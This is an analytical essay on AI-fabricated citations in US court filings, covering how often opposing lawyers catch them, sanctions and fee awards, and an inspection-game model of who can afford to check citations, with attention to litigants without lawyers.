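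A free checker could still save the tenant a lot of work on a single brief. The landlord's brief has 30 citations, one of them fabricated. At the same rates, the checker would probably flag the fabricated case and one or two of the correct ones. The tenant could check those in about an hour and a half, instead of spending 14 hours on the whole brief.

But false alarms are most likely for citations that free databases lack, which the tenant can't check by hand either. The landlord's brief has two such citations, the real but unpublished state rulings. If a checker flags each of them as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged missing citations, it has an 88% chance of flagging at least one. At GPT-5's rate, the chance is 44%. The firm could open both rulings on Westlaw and dismiss the warnings within minutes, but the tenant would have two or three warnings and no way of telling which case is fake.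 A tenant who reported them all to the judge could be accusing the landlord's lawyer of inventing a real ruling.

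## How well opposing lawyers catch false citations in court

American courts leave much of the citation checking to the opposing party. A lawyer who receives a brief has to answer it, and can weaken it by showing the judge that a cited case does not exist or is misdescribed. This exposes a false citation only if the lawyer looks up the case, recognises the error and reports it. The judge then needs to check only the few citations in dispute.

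Judges rely on opposing lawyers to catch false citations. *Landberg v. City of New York* was a 2026 appeal by a woman who had tripped on a sidewalk. While preparing for the hearing, the judges found at least three citations to apparently fictitious cases in her lawyer's brief, and ten others that misrepresented the law, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Presiding Justice Hector LaSalle then checked the opponents' papers, expecting them to mention the problem, but neither the landowner's lawyer nor the city's had raised it. "We rely on the bar so much in what we do," LaSalle said at the hearing, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*.

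### From a warning to a default judgment

The process worked, though slowly, in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in New York. According to Barago, Affable's lawyer filed a brief on a motion to dismiss that contained numerous false citations. Lawyers for a co-defendant, Top Experience, found them, sent Affable's lawyer the details and asked for a correction.

Affable's lawyer did nothing, so Top's lawyers wrote to the judge. The judge ordered Affable's lawyer to explain, and the lawyer responded with more AI-generated filings. The court said that at a hearing the lawyer "chose to give many answers, only a few of which were true". On February 5, 2026, the court entered a default judgment against Affable, so Affable lost as if it had never defended itself. The court also allowed Top's lawyers to apply for their fees.

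Affable probably lost the case as much because of its lawyer's behavior after the warning as because of the citations themselves. A prompt correction usually ends the matter much sooner. In April 2026 the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told its opponent Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known firms, that an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case contained citation errors, which Sullivan & Cromwell's own safeguards had missed. The firm had rules and compulsory training on the use of AI, but its lawyers had not followed the rules. After reviewing its work, Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to the court on April 18, listing the errors, including some in earlier submissions, and promising a corrected motion.

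A lawyer who is caught citing fake cases may keep citing them. In a New York foreclosure appeal, the bank's side noticed that the borrower's lawyer had cited six cases that do not exist. The lawyer blamed formatting mistakes and cited more fake cases, then admitted "a serious error" in a reply brief that contained still more. The bank's side therefore had to check every new filing. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* counts 23 fake citations in all and reports a $5,000 penalty for them.

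### Fees for the lawyers who find the errors

Lawyers charge for checking citations, and their clients can sometimes recover the money from the producer. Under Rule 11, the party asking for sanctions must first send its motion to the other side and wait 21 days. If the other side corrects the filing in that time, the party cannot file the motion. A producer who corrects the errors promptly can therefore leave the opponent to pay for finding them. A judge can also start Rule 11 proceedings without a motion, but may then only order a penalty paid to the court, not the opponent's fees. Judges have other powers to award fees.

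In *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an employment case in Arizona, the defendant's lawyers found fabricated citations in the complaint and in later filings. The plaintiff's lawyers submitted several corrections but did not fix everything, and they blamed a law clerk for filing the wrong version of a brief. The defendant asked for sanctions. In March 2026 the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms to pay for the time spent on identifying the fabricated citations and on the sanctions motion.

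In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a California case, the plaintiff's lawyer reported false citations in the defendant's motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial. The defendant offered to withdraw the motion. In October 2025 the court allowed the defendant to refile it without the invented cases, but not to replace them with real ones. The court also awarded fees for the work the plaintiff's lawyer had done on the citation errors after answering the motion.

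*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reviewed Rule 11 decisions on lawyers' AI errors and found fee awards in only a limited number of them. The fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, but fee awards can be much larger. In an Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

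A party that wants its fees paid needs to have found the errors itself and kept records. The winners of the $8,000 award in *Williams v. Honl* had submitted a detailed billing statement. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, two defendants reported nonexistent cases in the plaintiff's papers. A third defendant had not mentioned them in its reply, and asked for fees only after the judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain. The judge denied the request in April 2026 because nothing showed that the third defendant's lawyers had spent any particular time on the fabricated citations.

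### Errors that the other side missed

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California appeal in which the judges complained about the time they had lost, the opposing side apparently learned of the fabricated citations only from the court's order. The court refused their request for fees for that reason. It found the appeal frivolous and fined the appellant's lawyer $10,000, payable to the court. The court said it could have struck out the brief or dismissed the appeal, but it considered the arguments on their merits because the opponents had done so.

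Government lawyers miss fake cases too. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration case in the federal appeals court in Chicago, the petitioner's brief cited two nonexistent cases and a made-up quotation. They appeared in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely appeal judges should examine the decision below. Lawyers often copy this section from one brief to the next, and the petitioner's lawyer, who denied using AI, thought she had done so. The court wrote in March 2026 that the government's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

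The same court soon had a much worse example than two fake cases in a routine passage, which are easy to overlook. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, decided on June 1, 2026, about half of the cases in the petitioner's brief either did not exist or were falsely attributed to that court. The government's lawyers had not pointed this out. The judges fined the petitioner's lawyer $5,000 and told the government that its own brief would have been stronger if it had addressed the fabrications.

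In *Noland*, *Dec* and *Landberg*, the side that missed the errors won anyway. Opposing lawyers check citations in order to win, so one who expects to win on another point may see no need to look up every case. This is a weakness of relying on opponents, because even an error that won't change the result matters to the court, whose opinion may guide later cases.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the Mississippi city over legal fees. The city's lawyers cited one invented case when they asked for summary judgment, and three more when they challenged Withers's bill for some of his costs. His lawyers cited two in their answer to the summary judgment motion. Judge Sharion Aycock found all six. According to *Sanctions Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, all four lawyers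 first learned of the fake cases when Aycock ordered them to explain.

On each side, one lawyer had used AI without checking the results, and a local lawyer had allowed their name on the papers without reading the cases cited. Lawyers who don't check the citations in their own briefs are unlikely to check those in their opponent's.

The judge had not found everything either. One of Withers's lawyers later reviewed all of their side's filings in the case and found a fake quotation, several misrepresentations of law, and another filing that cited one of the two invented cases.

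The lawyer who wrote the city's briefs told Aycock that her statements of law were correct, even though the cases she cited for them were invented. Aycock gave her no credit for this, but it may help explain why opposing lawyers miss such citations. An opponent who agrees with a statement of law has little reason to look up the case cited for it.

Aycock cancelled the trial. In June 2026 she fined the four lawyers a total of $8,000 and removed them all from the case. Withers and the city, who had not written any of the briefs, had 60 days to find new lawyers.

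A false citation can end up in a court order drafted by the side it hurts. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* (2026) gives the fullest account of a California case in which Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody of their dog. Munoz's lawyer sent a letter refusing the request and citing two cases that do not exist. Torres Campos's lawyer replied without questioning them. After a hearing, the judge asked her to draft the order, and then adopted it even though she had cited the fake cases in it as if they were real.

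Torres Campos, who wanted to see his dog, appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on two fake cases. The appeal court agreed that this was an error, but held in March 2026 that he had forfeited the argument because his lawyer had not objected to the citations and had put them into the order herself. The court could have overlooked the forfeiture, but declined to excuse her failure to verify the citations. Torres Campos therefore bore the consequences of an error that both lawyers and the judge had had a chance to catch.

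### Do lawyers have to check their opponent's citations?

Several judges now say they expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. The most direct statement is in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025. After a hearing, Judge Laurie Miller looked up the main cases in both sides' briefs and found that some of one side's did not exist. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases cited against his client. Miller did not punish him, but wrote that lawyers have an obligation to complete "a basic cite-check of the cases cited by the other side" and that a court should not be the last line of defence against fictional cases.

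Miller did not define a basic cite-check, and the cost depends on what it includes. For the landlord's brief, the small firm would charge about $175 for the lookups alone and $1,625 for a full check. Miller pointed out that a Westlaw tool makes the work faster, although she did her own check by reading the cases. The *Landberg* judges seem to expect a full check, since they also criticised the opposing lawyers for missing the misrepresented sources.

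Two federal judges said less about how thoroughly opposing lawyers should check citations. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a Texas case from July 2025, a lawyer's brief contained only one genuine case, which came from the city's filing. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo wrote that the city could have flagged the fake ones and asked for more diligence in future. In December 2025, Aycock, who had found the six fake cases in *Withers* earlier that month, quoted Garcia Marmolejo in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* and said that she expected all parties to flag the misuse of AI.

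Thomas Wilkinson, a Philadelphia lawyer who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers "whose own submissions are accurate" would be a slippery slope. He thinks the rules against false statements should not apply to lawyers who neither signed the inaccurate filing nor told the court anything untrue. But he accepts that courts now expect more, and he thinks it is no longer enough for lawyers to look up an opponent's citation only if it seems odd or matters to the argument, as they used to.

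April Dawson, a law school dean in North Carolina who has followed these decisions, sees checking an opponent's citations as part of a lawyer's ordinary job. A lawyer should read the cases an opponent relies on in order to answer them, and will then notice if one does not exist. This is a good argument for the cases at the centre of a dispute, but it is weaker for routine citations like those in *Dec*, which the other side may not want to contest.

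Eugene Volokh, a law professor, at first objected that lawyers had no need to check every one of the other side's citations, because many support uncontroversial points and looking them up spends the client's money, even with software. An earlier post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, had given other reasons for holding back. A lawyer may not want to annoy the judge with many objections, or may believe that the other side's case has already collapsed.

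Volokh has since changed his advice, mainly because of how judges react. He doubts that a court would sanction a lawyer for missing an opponent's fake citation, but thinks the judge might well be annoyed. He suggests that lawyers who have Westlaw run its document checker on the other side's filings as well as their own.

As of mid-2026, American lawyers had no general legal duty to search an opponent's papers for errors. Hoffee and Berman, in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, read *Dec* and the dog case as stopping short of imposing one. They do not think Rule 11 would support sanctions against a lawyer who missed fake cases unless that lawyer had repeated them in a signed response. Professional rules require lawyers to report serious misconduct by other lawyers, but only once they know about it. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing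 Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* argues that California's reporting rule, combined with *Noland*, implies a duty of diligence. It concedes that the state's rules do not explicitly require lawyers to check an opponent's citations, and a duty to report known misconduct does not by itself require lawyers to look for it.

No judge in these cases fined a lawyer merely for missing the other side's errors. But clients lost a claim for fees in *Noland* and an argument on appeal in the dog case because their lawyers missed them. Those risks probably matter more to a lawyer deciding whether to check than the unsettled question of whether there is a duty to do so.

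### How often does the opponent find the error?

Nobody seems to have measured how well opposing lawyers catch false citations. Bloomberg Government reports that they "often" point out fake cases and that judges "sometimes" discover them, but gives no numbers. The larger counts don't separate errors caught by opposing lawyers from those caught by courts. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyses 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in which the opposing lawyer, the court or both had identified a lawyer's errors. A search by Thomson Reuters found 22 cases in about a month in which "courts or opposing parties" had discovered fake citations.

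A small hand count gives a rough picture. It covers the US disputes named above that had lawyers on both sides and a clear account of who noticed the errors first. It also includes *Mata v. Avianca* and *Benjamin v. Costco*, in which a New York magistrate judge found five fake cases.

| Who noticed first | Number | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Another party's lawyers | 9 | *Mata*, *Flycatcher*, the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, *Honl*, *Montes*, *Support Community*, *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the New York foreclosure appeal, the Illinois case |
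| The court | 9 | *Noland*, *Dec*, *Perez-Castillo*, *Landberg*, *Withers*, *Nuvola*, *Elizondo*, *Billups*, *Benjamin* |
| Nobody until after the judge's order | 1 | Torres Campos and Munoz |

Most of these cases come from articles about lawyers who won fees for finding errors or judges who scolded lawyers for missing them, so the even split largely reflects the choice of articles and is not an estimate of the true share. The cases do show that opposing lawyers, including those for government departments and cities, repeatedly miss errors that a judge then finds. Someone could get a much better estimate by randomly sampling the 587 US entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers and reading each sampled decision to see who raised the problem.

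Even that would only describe the errors that reached a published decision. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a study of 520 cases from ten countries and territories by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, explains that an opponent may raise an error and settle it before the hearing, in which case the final decision may never mention it. If Affable's lawyer had corrected the brief when Top's lawyers asked, there might have been nothing to record. Published decisions therefore probably understate how often opponents catch errors.

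They also leave out every error that both the opponent and the judge missed. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) notes the same gap in a count of 111 Canadian decisions. Without the missed errors, nobody can calculate what share of all errors opposing lawyers catch. Measuring that share would require someone to independently check every citation in a random set of briefs, then see which of the errors the other side had reported.

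Which lawyers get caught may also depend on who is checking. Of the 129 firms and government offices in Pfefferkorn's sample, half were lawyers working alone and 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. In 56% of the cases, the errors came from the plaintiff's side. Small firms may well make more of these mistakes, because they have fewer colleagues to review a draft and less money for research. But a small firm that sues a large company also faces an opponent better equipped to check its citations.

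## When checking pays: a model with a limited budget

A party that checks its opponent's brief pays for the check whether or not the brief contains an error. The check is worth the money only if errors are common enough, which depends on how careful producers are. Producers have less reason to be careful when a check is unlikely. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Tsebelis (1990) used it to study crime and policing, and Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, applied his model to tax evasion. Adding a spending limit to the game gives a rough idea of what happens when one side cannot afford to check.

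### The inspection game

The producer either checks the AI's draft carefully, at a cost of k, or submits it unchecked. For simplicity, we assume that a checked filing has no errors and an unchecked one always has an error that helps the producer. If the opposing party finds the error, the producer loses F, which includes any fine and any damage to the case.

The opposing party doesn't know whether the producer was careful. It can check the filing at a cost of c or leave it unchecked. Assume for now that a check finds every error. If the opposing party finds an error, it gains g, such as an award of legal fees, and avoids L, the loss it would suffer if the judge believed the error.

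| | Opposing party checks | Opposing party does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Producer is careful** | Producer: −k; opposing party: −c | Producer: −k; opposing party: 0 |
| **Producer is careless** | Producer: −F; opposing party: g − c | Producer: 0; opposing party: −L |

If c is greater than g + L, checking never pays, even for a rich opponent. This may have happened in *Noland*, *Dec* and *Landberg*, where the opposing side missed the errors and won anyway, so its L was probably close to zero.

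When F is greater than k and g + L is greater than c, the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is a mixed one, in which the opposing party checks some of the time and the producer is careful some of the time, at rates that give neither side a reason to change. If the opposing party always checked, the producer would always be careful and the checks would find nothing. The opposing party would then stop checking, the producer would stop being careful, and checking would be worthwhile again.

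Let q be the probability of a check. Care costs the producer k, and carelessness costs qF on average. These are equal when q = k/F. The producer would always be careful if q were higher than this, and never careful if it were lower.

Let x be the probability that the producer is careless. A check costs c and is worth x(g + L) on average, so it breaks even when **x = c/(g + L)**. In a large group of producers, x can be the share who are careless, so nobody has to choose at random.

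### A worked example

Suppose care costs the producer $400 and getting caught costs $5,000, the penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*. A check costs the opposing party $600, for two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Finding an error is worth $6,000 because it avoids a $5,000 loss and brings a $1,000 gain. These amounts are only illustrations.

The opposing party then checks 400/5,000 = 8% of filings, and 600/6,000 = 10% of producers are careless. Most of the errors go undetected, and they remain in 9.2% of all filings. The opposing party loses an average of $500 per filing whether it checks or not.

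Judges who rely on the opposing side to point out errors can learn little from its silence. If the opposing side raises no objection, the chance that the filing contains an error falls only from 10% to 9.3%, because the opposing side probably didn't check it. In this model, opposing parties help the court mainly by giving producers a reason to be careful, and they catch few of the errors that remain.

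Real checks also miss some errors. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a parameter for inspection efficiency, which works much like recall. The new equilibrium rates are the old ones divided by recall. At 84% recall, the opposing party checks 9.5% of filings and 11.9% of producers are careless. Carelessness rises because a weaker check is worth less to the opposing party.

### Why a higher penalty does not reduce carelessness

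If the cost of getting caught doubles to $10,000, carelessness at first costs more than it saves, so more producers are careful. Checks then find fewer errors, and opposing parties cut back until they check only 4% of filings, half the previous rate. By then, carelessness is back at 10%, and the share of filings with an undetected error has risen slightly, from 9.2% to 9.6%.

Tsebelis likewise concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, a harsher penalty for crime does not change how often people offend at equilibrium. This contradicted a 1968 argument by the economist Gary Becker, who favoured very high penalties with very little detection. Spengler explains in a paper on corruption that Becker treats the chance of detection as given, whereas in Tsebelis's game the police choose how much to inspect.

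The formula for carelessness, c/(g + L), contains only the opposing party's costs and gains, so the effect of a penalty depends on who receives it. If $2,000 of the penalty went to the opposing party, finding an error would be worth $8,000 to that party and carelessness would fall to 7.5%. An award of fees reduces carelessness in this way, but a fine paid to the court, as in *Mata*, does not.

Some researchers dispute the result. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke the payoffs into smaller parts, rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated groups of citizens and inspectors who copy peers with better results. In groups of limited size, chance eventually leaves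 either every citizen a criminal or none. Crime was more likely to disappear under high penalties, or under light ones only slightly above the gain from crime, than under moderate ones.

Real lawyers probably fall in between. The equilibrium result holds only if opposing parties notice that producers have become more careful and check less in response. That could take years, and a higher penalty may deter carelessness in the meantime.

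### When the opposing party has less than $600

Suppose the opposing party has only $200 to spend. It cannot afford the check, so q is zero. A careless producer then saves $400 at no risk, so the rate of carelessness rises from 10% to 100%, and the opposing party's average loss rises from $500 to $5,000 per filing. The same happens at any budget too small to buy the check, even $599.

An opponent who has the $600 for a check spends it on only 8% of filings, an average of $48 per filing, and the prospect of a check keeps 90% of producers careful. The poorer party is $4,500 worse off per filing because it lacks $600 that it would seldom have needed to spend.

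Carelessness jumps to 100% only if the producer knows that the other side can't pay for the check. Suppose half of all opposing parties could afford it, but producers couldn't tell which. Those who could would check 16% of the filings they received, or 8% of all filings, and carelessness would stay at 10%. The poorer half would face the same rate of carelessness as the richer half, without checking anything. In court, however, the producer can usually tell, because a party without a lawyer signs its own papers.

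A cheaper check might fit the budget. For the landlord's brief with 30 citations, the small firm could look up every case for $175. If this exposed half of the careless filings, the firm would check 16% of the time and carelessness would fall to 5.8%. That is lower than with the full $600 check because the lookup would expose half as many careless filings for less than a third of the price.

But producers can adapt by looking up the cases they cite without reading them. The remaining errors would be misrepresented sources and other mistakes that a lookup cannot find. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a paper on how people can verify a language model's claims, requires that a check have a known chance of exposing an error and that a person be able to carry it out. An opponent with $200 can pay for the lookup, but its chance of exposing an error shrinks once producers expect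 it. Reading the opinions would expose more errors, but this opponent can't afford it.

Most lawsuits also involve more than one filing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect, and an inspected party who can count the inspections. If the inspector can commit in advance to the right random schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A tenant who can afford only one check has a similar problem, because a landlord's lawyer who sees objections to the first brief may guess that nobody will pay to check the second.

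### How many filings would a court have to check?

A court could check filings when the opposing party cannot afford to. Suppose it announces that it will check a random share a of all filings, with recall r. A careless producer then expects to lose arF, so being careful is at least as good a choice if **ar ≥ k/F**. In the example, k/F is 8%. With 84% recall, about what GPT-5 achieved in the test by Liu and colleagues, the court has to check at least 9.5% of filings.

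At $600 per check, this would cost about $57,000 per thousand filings, compared with $600,000 to check them all. A lower rate would still catch some errors, but in the model it deters nobody. If the court checked 5%, a careless producer facing an opponent without money would expect to lose $210, which is less than the $400 that care costs.

The required checking rate could be lower in practice, because a careless filing often contains several errors and the court needs to find only one. False alarms would raise it. If the court wrongly penalised 10% of the careful filings it checked, producers would gain less from being careful, and the court would have to check 10.8% of filings. Somebody therefore has to review an automated checker's warnings before the court punishes anyone.

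The court also has to keep auditing at the rate it announced. If the audits work, nearly all of them find nothing, and a busy judge will be tempted to drop them. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models AI agents that audit each other's stated reasons, and it fixes the audit probability and the number of claims per audit in advance.

The simulations by Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest what could happen without such a commitment. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. The outcome depended on whether crime began above or below the rate at which inspections pay for themselves, which is 10% in the example here. If it began below that rate, inspectors stopped inspecting and everyone eventually turned to crime. A court where errors are rare could make the same mistake by concluding that audits are a waste of money.

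### Penalties that the producer cannot pay

So far the producer has been able to pay $5,000. A producer with only $1,000 can lose no more than that, however large the fine, so the court has to check more often to make up for the smaller penalty. With 84% recall, the required checking rates are as follows.

| Most the producer can lose | Share of filings the court must check |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 9.5% |
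| $2,000 | 23.8% |
| $1,000 | 47.6% |
| $500 | 95.2% |
| Less than $476 | No rate is high enough |

Even with perfect recall, no audit rate gives a producer whose maximum loss is under $400 a financial reason to be careful, because paying the penalty every time would cost less.

Courts can also penalize a litigant by striking out a filing or dismissing a claim. A self-represented litigant with only $100 may still care a great deal about losing, so these penalties can deter someone whom a fine cannot. They work less well if the litigant expects to lose anyway and citing an invented precedent is their only chance.

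Another option is to collect the money first. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system for buying computing work from strangers. Workers and checkers must both pay a deposit before they start, and they can lose it by cheating. But a court that demanded deposits would shut out poor litigants with honest claims.

Checking may also cost more than a party can afford. A self-represented litigant without access to Westlaw, for example, may have no affordable way to verify an unpublished ruling. In that case a penalty can't make them check, but it can discourage them from citing the ruling or from filing at all.

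### Who pays for verification?

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies a related problem in economics. Two parties share a risk, such as an investor and a firm whose earnings only the firm can see. A check reveals the earnings without error but costs the firm money. The two agree in advance on what the firm will pay and when its earnings will be checked.

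If checks can't be random, the best agreement looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum and nobody checks its accounts. If it earns too little to pay that sum, it declares bankruptcy, submits to a check and pays less. The firm gains nothing by falsely claiming low earnings, because the check would reveal the true amount. Townsend also found that random checks can do better, which gives some support to auditing a random share of filings.

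In Townsend's model, the party who already knows the truth pays for the check. In a lawsuit that would be the producer, who at least knows whether anyone read the cases. Courts usually leave the cost with the opposing party instead, at least until they award fees. If that party can't pay, nobody checks, and the threat of a check no longer keeps the producer honest. Similarly, if the investor in Townsend's model couldn't afford an auditor, the firm could claim every year that it had no money.

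A different problem arises when checkers have little to lose. When Ethereum, a public ledger of digital transactions, started in 2015, computer operators called miners competed for payment to add the next batch of transactions. They were also expected to check each other's batches for free, but those who spent a long time checking fell behind. Rational miners therefore had good reason to accept batches they hadn't checked. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma.

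In July 2015, many Bitcoin miners skipped the checks, and invalid versions of the ledger persisted. In a mailing-list post a week later, Wilcox (2015) imagined a miner called "Charlie the Cheapskate", who saves money by not checking while everyone else does. Any other miner can reason the same way. Journal reviewers are in much the same position as Charlie, because they lose very little by missing an invented reference.

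In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) proved a theorem about this dilemma. Suppose checking takes resources, honest work always passes, and the checker can only report success or failure. Then no system of rewards and penalties has an equilibrium in which the producer is always honest and the checker always checks. If every producer were honest, a checker could report success without looking and always be right. Penalties can make cheating rarer but cannot end it. The problem also affects people who want to confirm that somebody trained an AI model as promised, because they have to repeat part of the training.

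Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly, while a prize for finding errors attracts nobody if errors seem too rare. TrueBit therefore plants errors in one task out of a thousand, on average, and pays a large prize to whoever finds one. If a check cost $600, the prize would have to be at least $600,000 to cover the thousand checks it takes to find a planted error. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that each customer would have to pay five to 50 times the cost of the task to fund the checking.

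This solution assumes checkers can afford to work first and collect the prize later. A prize raises g, the gain from finding an error, but the opposing party still has only $200 today. Someone would have to lend it the money for the check, or do the work in exchange for a share of the prize.

### When can a judge rely on the two sides?

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties gives a decision-maker all the relevant information. It assumes the parties' information is verifiable, which fits citations well, since a judge can open a case once somebody points to it. A sophisticated judge who knows the subject and what each side wants may not need competing parties. For example, a judge who knows that a lawyer could easily attach a copy of an opinion can be suspicious when the copy is missing.

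A judge who knows less can still do well if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side wants to reveal what the other wants to hide. But this works only if the side that wants to reveal something has the information. A tenant who can't open the cited ruling wants to expose the error as much as a rich opponent would, but has nothing to show the judge. The judge then has to be suspicious of the citation without the tenant's help.

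*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares a judge who hears both sides with one who investigates alone. Hearing both sides is better even if the lone investigator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because when the judge puts the burden of proof on the right party, that party's failure to prove its point is informative. But if a party fails because it couldn't afford the evidence, its failure shows only that it lacked the money. The comparison also assumes that the parties are as well informed as the judge, which isn't true of a tenant without a database.

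In a working paper of the same title, Shin (1997) found that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before. If this holds for citations, giving the tenant a little help may achieve less than one would hope, and giving full access to the sources may achieve much more.

In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) are less convinced that hearing both sides is better. In their model, a court that hears both sides compares the most favourable evidence each can produce, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Neither method is always better. The first would presumably favour the richer side if the other could not pay to look for evidence.

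*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be better to have two people each argue one side than one person investigate both. If an investigator's pay depends only on the final decision, evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other, and finding both goes unrewarded. Two advocates avoid this problem, but somebody has to pay each of them enough to make the search worthwhile. In most civil cases the parties hire their own advocates, and a party without money may have none.

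### How well does the model fit real producers?

The producers in the model know the odds and weigh them, but many real producers don't. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of his cases was real and believed the answer. The lawyer in the New York foreclosure appeal kept citing fake cases after the bank's side had started checking, when anyone weighing the odds would have stopped.

The results change if some producers, say 20%, don't know that chatbots invent cases. A $600 check is then worth $1,200 on average, so opposing parties with enough money check every filing, and all the calculating producers are careful. Fines don't deter the other 20%, because they don't see the risk, but a warning might make them careful. If only 5% are unaware, the calculating producers are careless just often enough to bring the overall rate of carelessness back to 10%.

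Opposing lawyers clearly don't check everything. Perhaps careless filings are rarer than one in ten, or lawyers underestimate how common they are, or less than $6,000 is at stake for them. Some producers are also careful out of habit or professional pride, even against an opponent who can't check. The 100% carelessness figure is therefore the least realistic number in the model, though carelessness probably does rise when the opponent can't check.

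Better drafting tools may reduce errors less than one would expect. The model assumed that every careless filing contains an error, but an unchecked brief with ten citations would contain a false one about 49% of the time at GPT-5.1's error rate and about 12% at the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues measured. In equilibrium, 20% of producers submit unchecked drafts in the first case and 83% in the second. Either way, 10% of all filings contain an error, because producers respond to better drafts by checking less. That share falls only once fewer than 10% of unchecked drafts contain errors, at which point it is no longer worthwhile for anyone to check filings or for producers to take care.

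Cheaper checking has a more direct effect. If a check cost $300 instead of $600, carelessness would fall from 10% to 5%, and an opponent with $300 could afford one. Another way to save money is to run a cheap check on everything and use the result to decide when to run an expensive one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses this approach for verifying the reasoning of language models. Rarely accepting wrong answers while also rarely rejecting right ones may still require frequent use of the expensive check.

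The tenant in the earlier example could do something similar with a free citation checker, but still couldn't open the two unpublished rulings. The tenant has no access to them, and the model represents that obstacle only as a price.

Better tools should make care cheaper for the producer too. If care cost $200, the court would need to check only 4.8% of filings, and smaller penalties would be enough to deter poorer producers.

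A lawyer who appears before the same judge every month also has a reputation to protect, and may lose far more than $5,000 by citing an invented case. If the loss were $50,000, a court could keep that lawyer careful by checking about 1% of filings. Without that audit, the lawyer's opponents would check less, and carelessness would settle at 10% again.

A company that faces many lawsuits can benefit from checking more often than any one case justifies, because lawyers who sue it later will know to be careful. A tenant who expects to be in court only once doesn't have this reason to check, and the landlord's lawyer hasn't learned to be careful from the tenant's earlier cases, because there are none.

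## What happens when one side has no means to check

In the inspection game, producers stop being careful once they know that the other side can't check. In civil court, they can often tell when this is the case. A tenant or debtor without a lawyer may receive a brief with citations they can't verify. If a defendant never responds to the lawsuit, only the judge is left to check the plaintiff's filing. The richer side can also bear the cost, when someone without a lawyer files a document containing AI-generated errors and the opponent has to pay a lawyer to find them.

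### How many parties have no lawyer

The most detailed national figures are more than ten years old. *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (National Center for State Courts, 2015) examined 925,344 non-family cases that courts in ten urban counties closed between July 2012 and June 2013. In 76% of them, at least one party had no lawyer, usually the defendant. In the higher-level trial courts, both sides had lawyers in 45% of cases, down from about 95% in 1992, although the study behind the 1992 figure counted representation differently.

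Newer figures from Colorado show an even larger gap between the two sides in everyday cases. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers cases filed between July 2025 and June 2026. The state's county courts mostly hear debt collection cases, along with evictions, restraining orders and name changes.

| Courts | Filing side without a lawyer | Responding side without a lawyer |
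|---|---|---|
| Ten urban counties, 2012–13 | 8% | 74% |
| Colorado county courts, civil cases | 17% | 96% |
| Colorado district courts, civil cases | 16% | 61% |
| Colorado family cases | 76% | 74% |

The first row gives shares of cases, and the others give shares of parties. Colorado's counts imply that only the side that filed had a lawyer in at least 81% of county court cases. The final share may be a little lower, because some defendants may have hired a lawyer since Colorado extracted the data in late July 2026.

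These figures include both people who argue their own case and people who never respond and may lose by default. In the ten counties, 20% of cases ended in a default judgment. Another 26% ended in a judgment whose type wasn't recorded, and many of those were probably defaults too.

### When a check costs more than the debt

Even a defendant who can afford a lawyer may sensibly decide not to hire one. Half of the default awards in the ten counties were for $2,442 or less. In a survey of Utah lawyers, the National Center for State Courts found that taking a debt case through trial cost each side a median of $2,698. A defendant who spent that much and won could still be worse off than if they had paid the debt.

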